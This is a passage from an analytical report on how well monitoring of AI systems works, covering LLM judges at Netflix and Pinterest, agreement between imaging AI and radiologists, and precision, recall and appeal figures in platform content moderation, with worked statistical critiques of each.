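Over the four and a half months of daily readings, the judge's J rose by 0.17 to 0.55 on the four measures Meta tracked, and the reviewers' J rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Both then stayed roughly flat for ten weeks, except that the judge's J on knowledge gaps fell by about two fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the audit reference on every measure.

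Luo and Gao call the reviewers' score unmeasurable from the point where it appears perfect, and advise against reporting any figure for them after that. An audit can measure reviewers only if the auditor might reach a different verdict. Reviewers who are wrong about one conversation in five have roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting 50 in a row right, so it is much more likely that the reference had stopped being independent of their labels. Luo and Gao do not identify the cause, but auditors could have begun to accept existing labels by default, or software could have copied a reviewer's label into the reference whenever nobody overruled it.

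The problem could also affect the judge's evaluation. If the reference had become a copy of the reviewers' labels, the judge's J against it would measure only how well the judge matched the reviewers. A dashboard tracking agreement between reviewers and auditors would have shown its highest agreement ever.

### Netflix's alarm band

Netflix uses a panel of raters as its reference and lets their disagreement set the alarm. Kong and colleagues describe how at least three people label each of about 300 explanations a week. Netflix draws the sample in fixed proportions from explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and includes extra ones for new titles. The majority label serves as the truth. Netflix scores the judge and each rater against it and raises an alarm if

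judge's score < raters' mean score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

One of the scores is the share of bad explanations that the judge or rater rejects. This is sensitivity in the sense used so far, although Netflix calls it specificity because it counts a pass as the positive result. With three hypothetical raters, the rule might work like this:

| | Raters' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Alarm below |
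|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 92%, 88%, 84% | 88% | 4 points | 80% |
| Week with more disagreement | 96%, 84%, 72% | 84% | 12 points | 60% |

A judge that rejects only 62% of bad explanations sets off the alarm in the first week but not in the second. Kong and colleagues deliberately widen the band so that a week of difficult items does not count against the judge. But difficult items already lower the raters' mean. In the example, the alarm line drops by 20 points, only 4 from the lower mean and the other 16 from the wider band. Raters may also disagree because a guideline is unclear or a new rater is badly trained, which widens the band even if the items are no harder.

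Three raters are also too few to estimate spread well. If raters' scores follow a normal distribution with a true standard deviation of 4 points, the estimate from three of them will be between 0.6 and 7.7 points in 95% of weeks. With a mean of 88%, the alarm line could therefore fall anywhere from 73% to 87%, even if the raters and items had not changed.

Under the same assumptions, and if the judge's score varies by chance as much as a rater's, a judge exactly as good as the average rater would set off a false alarm in about 11% of weeks on each measure. If that judge then lost 8 points of sensitivity, the alarm would go off in 57% of weeks if the raters' true spread was 4 points, but in only 23% if it was 12 points. Netflix could make the band more stable by pooling the spread over many weeks. With three raters a week for twenty weeks, the estimate would fall between about 3.1 and 4.9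 points if the true spread was 4.

Netflix's five-week test produced no alarms. The company checked three measures each week, on the full sample and on new titles, which makes at least 30 comparisons. By the calculation above, a judge only as good as the average rater on a panel of three would have caused about three false alarms. The rule is also slightly biased against the judge, because each rater helps to decide the majority label. Three raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, each match the majority 91% of the time, while an equally accurate judge matches it 88% of the time. The absence of alarms therefore suggests that the judge scored above the average rater, that the raters disagreed widely or that the panel was larger than three. Kong and colleagues publish no weekly scores that would show which explanation applies.

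The silence also does not show that the alarm can detect a degraded judge, since the judge was not known to have degraded during the test. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that automatic retuning has not yet been triggered in live use and that their experiments lasted months, not years. An operator could learn more by degrading the judge deliberately. Kleinkop and colleagues induced drift and found that repeated recalibration could restore performance with both judge models they tried, though the results depended on the timing and the tuning method. Netflix could run a weakened copy of its judge on the weekly sample, without letting it affect viewers, and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

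### What people found by reading

Netflix's raters and writing experts noticed problems that the agreement scores did not reveal. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they were worded. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Still others met every criterion but were confusing. The judge and the raters could agree on all of these because both worked from guidelines that did not cover the problem. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the judge.

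Netflix also checks whether the judge and the human rater reject an explanation for the same reason. The judge's reason becomes an instruction to the model that rewrites the explanation, so correctly rejecting an explanation for the wrong reason leads to a bad revision. A second language model compares the two reasons, and its verdicts matched those of trained people on 98.6% of 300 pairs. In an offline comparison, Netflix tuned its judges either on verdicts alone or on both verdicts and reasons. For one of the three criteria, tuning on verdicts alone sharply reduced the judge's ability to reject bad explanations at every step, so the procedure fell back on roughly the original rubric.

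*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automatic quality gate with an exhaustive human review of test conversations at Lumivate, a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the share of defects the gate would catch runs from 0% to 14%.

The LLM judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no category for such faults. The gate did not use the judge's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Retuning the judge to agree better with people would not have helped until somebody connected it to the gate. The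 conversations came from a test program, so the defect rate on real customers' orders may differ, but the missing connection would affect those orders too.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed stream

Kong and colleagues treat a lasting drop in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse, but a stricter judge would cause the same drop. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) shows how much strictness can change between versions of a model. Two versions each of Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed the same scientific papers, and the newer versions' acceptance rates were 52 and 53 percentage points lower. Running the same version again changed the verdict on no more than five papers. A conference that updated its AI reviewer between years and watched only the acceptance rate might conclude that the papers had become much worse.

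*Who Drifted* proposes an "anchor set" to separate the two explanations. The operator sets aside some human-labeled items before monitoring starts and regularly has the judge score them again. The items and their labels never change, so if the judge's scores on them shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

Pinterest already does this and adds a second check. It periodically reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of its golden set to detect software faults, and it tests the model on newly labelled items to see whether it can handle new kinds of content. Both checks are necessary because a judge can keep a perfect score on old items while missing every kind of violation that emerged after experts labelled those items.

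Pinterest has run a daily estimate of how often users see forbidden content for at least a year. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), people check a random subsample of each day's items, which Pinterest uses to track the labelling model's error rates. When the estimate jumps, Pinterest first has the model relabel the same items and sends experts the flags that most affect the estimate, because an increase in false alarms can cause such a jump. Pinterest keeps its absolute quality figures confidential, so outsiders can learn from the design but cannot check whether the model stayed accurate over the year.

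## Hospital data: agreement between imaging AI and radiologists

Pinterest keeps its quality figures confidential, but several groups of hospitals have published how often their radiologists agree with AI that reads the same scans. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). Some of these devices monitor scans for one urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, and alert the radiologist when they detect it.

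Radiology suits this kind of check because radiologists' routine reports include scans that the AI did not flag. However, radiologists may not judge independently, since they can often see the AI's result before they finish the report, and their reports may not be accurate enough to serve as reference labels.

In their joint statement, Brady and colleagues accept the radiologist's report as a stand-in for the truth, but only for findings that radiologists also report. Comparing the AI's output with the report may not work for measurements that people cannot easily repeat at scale, or for risk scores that only the patient's later history can confirm.

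Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 American and European radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. They found that the most common check was manually comparing AI results with past reports. Ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

### The Assess-AI registry

Asking radiologists is the simplest way to find out whether they agree with an AI, but few answer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that one hospital invited ratings of its AI's reports and received 638 over 13 weeks, covering 14.9% of the reports. Of these ratings, 78.1% were positive, and approval rose over the period. Approval across all the reports could have been anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on what radiologists thought of the unrated ones. One radiologist told Chow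 and colleagues in an interview that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and not when it is right. If so, approval could rise simply because annoyed users stop clicking.

The American College of Radiology, a professional body, avoids this problem by taking the radiologist's opinion from the report. Hospitals in its Assess-AI registry submit each AI result, the report text with the patient's identity removed, and details of the scan and the patient. The College's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that a language model then uses the report text to answer a question such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding in the brain. The registry compares this answer with the AI's result, and the share of matches is the concordance rate, or agreement rate. The College calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated them.

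The registry now covers twelve uses of AI, including the detection of lung clots and spinal fractures. Christoph Wald, vice chair of the American College of Radiology's Board of Chancellors, says in the College's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) that the registry's analytics show how AI tools perform over time. The College thus presents agreement with radiologists as information about the AI.

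The American College of Radiology gives each hospital a dashboard, updated monthly, that shows the hospital's concordance rate along with the national rate and its 95% confidence interval (*Assess-AI Report User Guide*, 2025). A rate outside that interval is not in itself a reason for alarm, because an ordinary interval for a national average narrows as more scans enter the registry, while one hospital's monthly rate still varies by chance. If the national rate were 95% across 100,000 scans, the interval would extend only 0.14 percentage points either side. A hospital that submitted 500 scans a month, and whose underlying rate equaled the national rate, would fall outside the interval in about nine months out of ten.

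The guide's advice on a rise in discordant cases is more useful. It tells hospitals to retrieve the individual cases, link them to their own records and look for the cause.

### From scan to concordance rate

Between the scan and the dashboard there are several steps, each of which can add an error:

| Step | Possible error | Effect on concordance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI processes the scan | It fails to return a result | None, because there is nothing to compare |
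| The radiologist sees the AI's result | The radiologist copies a mistake | Raises it |
| The radiologist reads the scan | The radiologist misses a finding or reports one that isn't there | Lowers it, unless the AI makes the same mistake |
| The radiologist writes the report | The wording is ambiguous | Either |
| A language model labels the report | It misreads the report | Usually lowers it |
| The registry averages the matches | The mix of patients, scanners or radiologists changes | Either |

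*Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* gives an idea of how much radiologists' own errors affect concordance. It compared an AI and the ordinary radiology reports with a consensus of experts. The AI differed from the experts on 4.17% of scans and the reports differed on 3.03%. The AI's concordance rate with the reports could therefore be anywhere from 92.8%, if the two were never wrong about the same scan, to 98.9%, if the AI shared every error in the reports. The AI also found 92% of bleeds while the radiologists found 88%, so a registry would count some of the AI's correct flags as false alarms.

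Errors by the language model matter most when the finding is rare. Suppose that 1,400 of 30,000 scans show bleeding and the AI finds 90% of them. If the language model wrongly reads bleeding into 1% of the other reports, it adds 286 false bleeds. The AI will have flagged few of those scans, so its measured sensitivity drops to about 75%. A new version of the language model could change every hospital's figures in the same month. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees raised this concern, saying that automatic extraction leaves a hospital with "two variables".

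### Two studies of language-model labels

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American radiology practices. Aidoc's AI flagged 13,569 of them (4.1%) for bleeding, and ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the radiologists' findings from their reports. To set the reference label, experienced radiologists reread 200 scans without seeing the AI's output. All 200 came from the flagged scans, according to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study.

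Carey reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that the AI's flag matched the radiologist's report on 60% of the 200 scans. Carey's percentages imply that about 72 of the 80 disagreements were false alarms. In another seven, the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed, mostly on night shifts. In the last one, ChatGPT had overlooked a description outside the report's summary section. The AI's true precision was therefore about 64%, close to the 60% agreement rate on flags.

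The study also offers a rare estimate of how often radiologists defer to a mistaken AI in ordinary practice. They accepted only one of the roughly 72 false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, still far below the 63% of false alarms that inexperienced readers copied in the laboratory experiment on brain scans. A false alarm about bleeding may be easier for a radiologist to dismiss than one about an aneurysm.

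Rohren and colleagues' review cannot show how many bleeds the AI missed, because nobody reread any of the 319,240 scans it had not flagged. The AI's sensitivity would be about 96% if one in 1,000 of those scans contained a bleed, and about 84% if one in 200 did. This problem, known as verification bias, also occurs with other diagnostic tests. It affects the radiologists' reported sensitivity of 93.6% too, because that figure covers only bleeds on scans the AI had flagged. These figures therefore cannot show whether radiologists read scans less carefully when the AI did not flag them.

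Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, did include scans that the AI had not flagged. They studied 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. An AI made by Viz.ai had flagged 4.9% of them. Nine language models labelled the summary section of each scan's report. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of these summaries, which covered every case where the AI disagreed with the language models' consensus and a small sample where it agreed.

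The two radiologists reread the reports, not the scans, so they could not catch a bleed that both the AI and the original radiologist had missed, or a false alarm that the original radiologist had accepted. The original radiologists could see the AI's result while they dictated, which Flanders and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias.

Of the 1,726 summaries, 236 (14%) were too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, for example because they said only that nothing had changed. Rohren and colleagues found no ambiguous reports among their 200. The difference probably reflects how the cases were chosen, since unclear wording is one reason disagreements appear. Flanders and colleagues excluded the ambiguous reports when scoring the language models. A registry that accepts only "positive" or "negative" has to classify each ambiguous report as one or the other.

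The choice of language model also changed how good the AI appeared. The AI's Matthews correlation was 0.571 against the majority label of all nine language models and 0.522 against the labels from GPT-4o alone, a statistically significant difference. Both comparisons used the same scans, reports and AI results. Flanders and colleagues traced one recurring error to their prompt, which did not stop the language models from counting swelling and bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

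### When agreement rises

Neither study followed the same radiologists for long enough to see whether their behaviour changed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses several years of records from a hospital system that began using an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The records cover 117,063 scans, a little over half of them taken after the AI was introduced.

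Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in its first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans on average. If it flagged that share in both years, overall concordance would have risen from roughly 94.6% to 96.5%, which would look like an improvement in the AI on a registry's dashboard.

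Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists learned from experience that the flags were usually right or simply began to defer to them. They also suggest that hospitals may encourage agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. The AI's vendor also improved the interface during these years, which may have made alerts harder to overlook.

Under all of these explanations, radiologists should have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. But the monthly share of scans with a diagnosed clot varied between 7% and 14% and showed no clear change, so the AI's flags or the mix of patients may have changed too.

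Follow-up scans could show whether the AI or the radiologist was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may still have been correct, because doctors usually treat a diagnosed clot with blood thinners and it may have dissolved before the follow-up scan.

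Radiologists also differed widely in how they used the AI, which the agreement rate did not show. Those who inspected its highlighted image for 8% of alerts and those who inspected it for 45% both accepted 81% of its flags, so the same agreement rate can evidently come from people who mostly ignore the AI and from people who check it closely. Radiologists who inspected the image for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91%.

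The FAMOS study, which tracked the findings of two chest X-ray AI products at British hospitals, treats rising agreement between reader and AI as a possible warning about the reader. Luis and colleagues recruited four readers at each of two NHS hospital trusts. In each of ten sessions over three months, every reader saw 18 X-rays, each with the AI's list of findings, and accepted or rejected each list as a whole.

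| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers | Senior trainee radiologists |
| Working conditions | Dedicated sessions | Alongside clinical duties |
| Estimated agreement at the start | 72% | 70% |
| Change in log-odds per session | −0.010 (P = 0.721) | 0.074 (P = 0.020) |
| Readers beyond the control limits | None | None |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of agreements to disagreements. At site 2, their increase of 0.074 per session corresponds to agreement rising from about 70% to a little over 80% across the ten sessions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.137, so the true rise could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

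The evidence for a rise is weak. At site 2, one reader's agreement with the AI rose over time while another's fell. The statistical model allowed readers to start at different levels but assumed they all had the same trend, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference between the two sites' trends is only just significant (P ≈ 0.05).

Even if agreement did rise, the reason is unclear. According to the study's abstract, the increase suggests "evolving automation bias", but according to its results section, the increase could equally reflect justified trust, because the study had no true labels. The radiologists may have learned which of the AI's findings were reliable.

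Every X-ray in the study already had a radiologist's report, which the readers did not see. Comparing the AI's findings with these reports might have helped explain why the readers' acceptance rose. Deference would be the likelier explanation if acceptance had risen mainly on X-rays where the report contradicted the AI. If it had risen mainly where the report supported the AI, the readers were probably learning to trust correct findings.

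### Is concordance about the AI or the radiologist?

The College uses the agreement rate to judge the AI, while Luis and colleagues use it to judge the readers. A rise from 70% to 80% would look like good news about the AI on an Assess-AI dashboard, but in FAMOS it would look like a reason to investigate the readers. Each interpretation is valid only if the other party has not changed. Luis and colleagues came close to meeting this condition, because neither vendor updated its product during the study and the X-rays were drawn at random from a fixed collection. Any real change in agreement therefore had to come from the readers or from chance differences in the cases they saw.

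A working hospital has no such control, because its software, scanners, patients and staff can all change in the same year. It could come closer to having one by hiding the AI's result on a random share of scans until the radiologist has recorded a reading. In the lung-clot study, this would often have required little change, because for the typical radiologist 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open.

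Fang and colleagues check the AI with five other models instead of a radiologist. These models cannot defer to the AI, but they can make the same mistakes. They add in their brief that when bleeds are rare, warnings about scans the AI marked as clear often cause more trouble through false alarms than they prevent by catching missed bleeds.

### What has exposed real faults

It is hard to find a public case in which falling agreement with radiologists revealed that an imaging AI had degraded. Brady and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that notices its bleed detector getting worse and traces the problem to one CT scanner after a software upgrade. They also describe a real failure involving an update to a breast-screening AI, but it appeared as a change in the share of women the AI flagged.

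In the 200 scans studied by Rohren and colleagues, the odds that a flag was false were about seven times as high for Philips scanners as for GE scanners. If 30% of GE flags were false, for example, 75% of Philips flags would be. *Beyond FDA Clearance (2024)*, which also used language models to label reports, found that an AI for brain bleeds had a sensitivity of 92.2% overall but 87.4% for outpatients, though the outpatient figure is imprecise. Both results show that comparing AI with radiologists can identify groups of scans on which the AI does worse. Neither shows a decline over time, and the scanner result relied on experts who reread the images.

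The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has found real faults by using simpler signals. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images instead of diagnosing disease.

| Signal | Cause |
|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | A changed scan description stopped images from reaching it |
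| Weekly runs of a prostate-outlining algorithm fell to zero | A change in the technical architecture blocked its images |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often | New CT scanners produced larger images and thinner slices |
| Radiologists' responses to a body-composition algorithm jumped | A new user was responding to the wrong algorithm's results |

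The problem with the artery algorithm took the longest to diagnose. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique, so the cause became clear only when Cook and colleagues compared them all in an annual review. The monthly failure rate had climbed through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%. After each failure, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 minutes when they could start from the AI's version. The clinic stopped using the algorithm on the unsuitable images and began developing a new one.

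An agreement rate would have missed the first three faults, because a scan without an AI result counts as neither a match nor a mismatch. The rate could even have risen if the AI would have misread the scans it failed to process. Hospitals can detect such faults by counting the eligible scans that never receive a result. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans Viz.ai's software failed to process, so their comparison would not have revealed a fault of this kind.

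## Platform data: appeals, reversals and error rates in content moderation

Hospitals can compare an imaging AI with reports that radiologists write anyway. Social media platforms have no such record, because no moderator ever looks at most posts. They check samples or wait for users to complain, and publish some of the results. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms handle content, makes part of this compulsory. The main published figures come from quite different kinds of review:

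| Figure | Who judges | Which items | Do they know the first verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's precision | People labelling for Meta | A sample of content Meta acted on | Probably, since all of it received the same verdict |
| TikTok's precision | Not stated | Automated removals in the EU | Not stated |
| Reversals on internal appeal | The platform itself | Decisions that users contest | Normally |
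| Overturn rate of an outside appeals body | The body's own experts | Disputes for which they can see the content | Yes |
| Prevalence | People, increasingly helped by AI | A sample of what users see | The sampling does not reveal it |

### Precision at Meta and TikTok

Meta first published its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026.

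Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label a sample of the content Meta acted on, sometimes with a second labeller and a third to break ties. Labellers who know the sample's purpose also know that Meta judged every item a violation. If they copied that verdict for 30% of items and judged the rest correctly, a measured precision of 91% would mean a true precision of 87%. Meta's precision figure also covers decisions by human moderators, so it can change even when the AI has not.

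Precision falls when false alarms surge. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

TikTok's figure is higher but harder to interpret. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those automated decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". If these percentages apply to all 112 million items, the remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months.

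Mobile Marketing Reads does not identify who confirmed the decisions. TikTok's quality team may have rechecked a random sample, as it does with video labels that TikTok's model assigns without human review. Or "confirmed" may mean only that nobody appealed successfully. That would be a much weaker check, because a wrongful removal would count as accurate if the owner didn't pursue an appeal.

In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements were therefore 4.8% of removals, twice the 2.4% error rate in the EU figure, although they should normally be fewer than mistakes because some people never contest a wrongful removal. The two figures may still be compatible, since the worldwide one covers only videos and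 includes removals by people, while the EU one includes comments, advertisements and product listings. But it would be unwise to assume that 97.6% of TikTok's automated video removals are correct.

The EU figure is also hard to compare with earlier ones. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The later total was four times as large and included comments for the first time. If the software classifies comments more accurately than videos, adding them raises its precision even if the software hasn't improved.

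### Recall under the Digital Services Act

Precision does not measure how many violations a system misses, so critics have long asked platforms to publish recall (sensitivity) as well. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's safety team, argues that the DSA mostly requires counts of removals and appeals. The one exception is "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, and Davy considers the figures platforms have published for these essentially meaningless.

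A new common reporting template, which covers accuracy, precision and recall, partly addresses this criticism. Platforms had to publish their first reports using it by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

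Together, the three figures reveal something about the items on which a platform tested its system. In the notation used earlier, with u for precision, the system's errors are its misses, p(1 − s), plus its false alarms, ps(1 − u)/u. These add up to 1 − A, where A is now the reported accuracy, so the share of violations among the tested items must be

p = (1 − A) / [(1 − s) + s(1 − u)/u]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures:

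| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
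| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

YouTube's row is the clearest real example of how high accuracy can hide missed violations. Taken literally, its figures mean that the system catches 3 of every 2,000 violations and has an accuracy of 98.9%. A system that removed nothing would have the same accuracy to within 0.01 percentage points.

Facebook's recall of 52% may be lower than TikTok's 93.8% simply because Facebook's test was stricter. The last column suggests that the two platforms measured different things. Violations are rare on any large platform, so a test set in which 96% of items are violations cannot resemble the whole stream. TikTok may have counted only violations that somebody had already caught. Its recall is also identical to the share of violating content that its automated systems handled without prior human review. If the two are the same quantity,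 a violating video that both the software and the moderators overlooked does not count as a miss, and a new way of evading TikTok's software would not lower the figure.

These inferences assume that each platform calculated all three figures on the same items. Snapchat cannot have done so, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall is at least 89% accurate, even allowing for rounding. It may have averaged figures from different countries or kinds of content.

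Meta's two sets of figures also differ. Its DSA reports for the second half of 2025 put the precision of automated moderation at 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram. Its worldwide figures for the third quarter, which include human decisions, imply that about one removal in ten was wrong. Either moderation is considerably worse outside the EU or when people are involved, or the two measurement methods are not equivalent.

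It is unclear which decisions count as automated. The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. YouTube reported 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules for user content, but the database held only 170,000 of them. The template also calls for accuracy in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram reported it for all 24.

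Some recall figures are now reported, but Davy's criticism still has force. Outsiders cannot use these figures to compare platforms, and a platform could raise its recall by testing on easier items.

### Reversals on appeal

In the DSA's first two years, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents these figures as evidence that users can exercise their rights. They are good evidence of that, but they don't measure the error rate of moderation, because users choose which decisions to appeal. The platforms were also judging their own decisions, and the Commission does not specify how often a person reviewed the appeals.

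Users who are still unhappy can take a dispute to an independent body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. At one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, experts decide whether a platform's decision followed the platform's own rules, so they know what that decision was. Between April 2025 and March 2026, they overturned 59% of the decisions they were able to review, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

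| Type of dispute | Reviewed with the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

Platforms influence which cases the experts can review. In 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those defaults as overturned would raise the overturn rate to 88%. The experts saw the content in only a third of about 1,800 disputes over removed content. The true overturn rate for these disputes could range from 17%, if every removal they did not see was correct, to 84%, if every one was wrong.

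The overall overturn rate also depends on the mix of disputes. If platforms supplied the content for another 5,000 suspended accounts and the experts overturned 35% of those too, the overall rate would drop from 59% to 44%, even if no platform changed how it moderates. Among disputes over content left up, the rate depends on how many concern hate speech. Hate speech makes up about two-thirds of these disputes and has an overturn rate of 70%, compared with just under half for everything else.

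Even so, these disputes are unusual because they let users expose misses. The experts found 1,006 cases in which a platform had wrongly left up content reported as hate speech. None of these would appear in a review of removals. They cannot show what share of hate speech the platforms miss, but the platforms can study the specific mistakes.

A rise in reversals can also be a warning sign. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta had begun to remove more harmless content, although more lenient appeal reviewers would have produced the same pattern. Direct estimates of precision before and after the change would have helped distinguish these explanations.

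### The advice Facebook received in 2019

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts in fields such as statistics and criminology, to advise it on this question. Princeton SPIA (2019) reports that Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired the group, and that Facebook paid its members but did not employ them.

The advisers recommended publishing accuracy rates alongside reversal rates, which they wrote "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy" (quoted by Davy). According to Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, they otherwise judged Facebook's measures reasonable and its internal accuracy audit well designed, "if executed as described". The condition matters because the group did not inspect the underlying data.

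Facebook soon began to publish how much content users appealed and how much it restored, but not how accurate its decisions were. Plumb, who led product policy research at the company, explained in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules, so it can be unclear whether Facebook labelled them "accurately". The company said it was refining its policies to reduce such cases and looking for an accuracy measure that ambiguous content would not distort.

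Ambiguous posts make precision hard to measure, which is a reason to publish it as a range. Suppose that of 100 removals, 85 are clearly right, 5 are clearly wrong and 10 are debatable. Precision is then between 85% and 95%, which is still informative, and a drop to between 70% and 80% would be a clear warning. Ambiguous posts also complicate reversal rates and prevalence, but Facebook published both. Meta did not publish its precision until six and a half years later.

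The advisers also wanted Facebook to compare its reviewers' judgments with how users understand the rules. Plumb replied that users often do not know the rules, so their opinions would not be a meaningful standard. That is fair if the aim is to measure how well Facebook enforces its written policy. But Facebook's software and reviewers can then agree perfectly while most users think Facebook is misapplying the policy.

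### Prevalence

Facebook preferred to measure prevalence, the share of content views that are views of violating content. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring pollutants in the air. The company samples views and has the content labelled, whether or not its software flagged it. Facebook (2021) contrasted prevalence with the "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. The proactive rate for hate speech had passed 97%, but Facebook acknowledged that this rate could not measure the violations it missed.

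Prevalence includes misses, so it is the most useful of these public figures for detecting a loss of sensitivity. But it measures what remains after all of a platform's defences have acted, so it also rises when users post more violations. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.155% to 0.205% of views. Meta attributes the rise to world events. If Facebook had previously stopped 90% of such views, a fall to 87% would have caused a similar rise.

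Measured prevalence can also change when reviewers label the sample differently. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labelled the samples. It had given the same explanation for several increases in the previous quarter. If this explanation is right, the earlier figures were too low, and nobody outside the company could have known.

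In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, which is plausible. But if AI labellers missed 30% of the violations that people would have marked, measured prevalence would fall by the same amount even though users saw the same content as before. This risk is greatest if similar models both enforce the rules and label the content. Meta could rule this out by having people and AI label the same sample blind and publishing both results.

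### Losing reviewers in 2020

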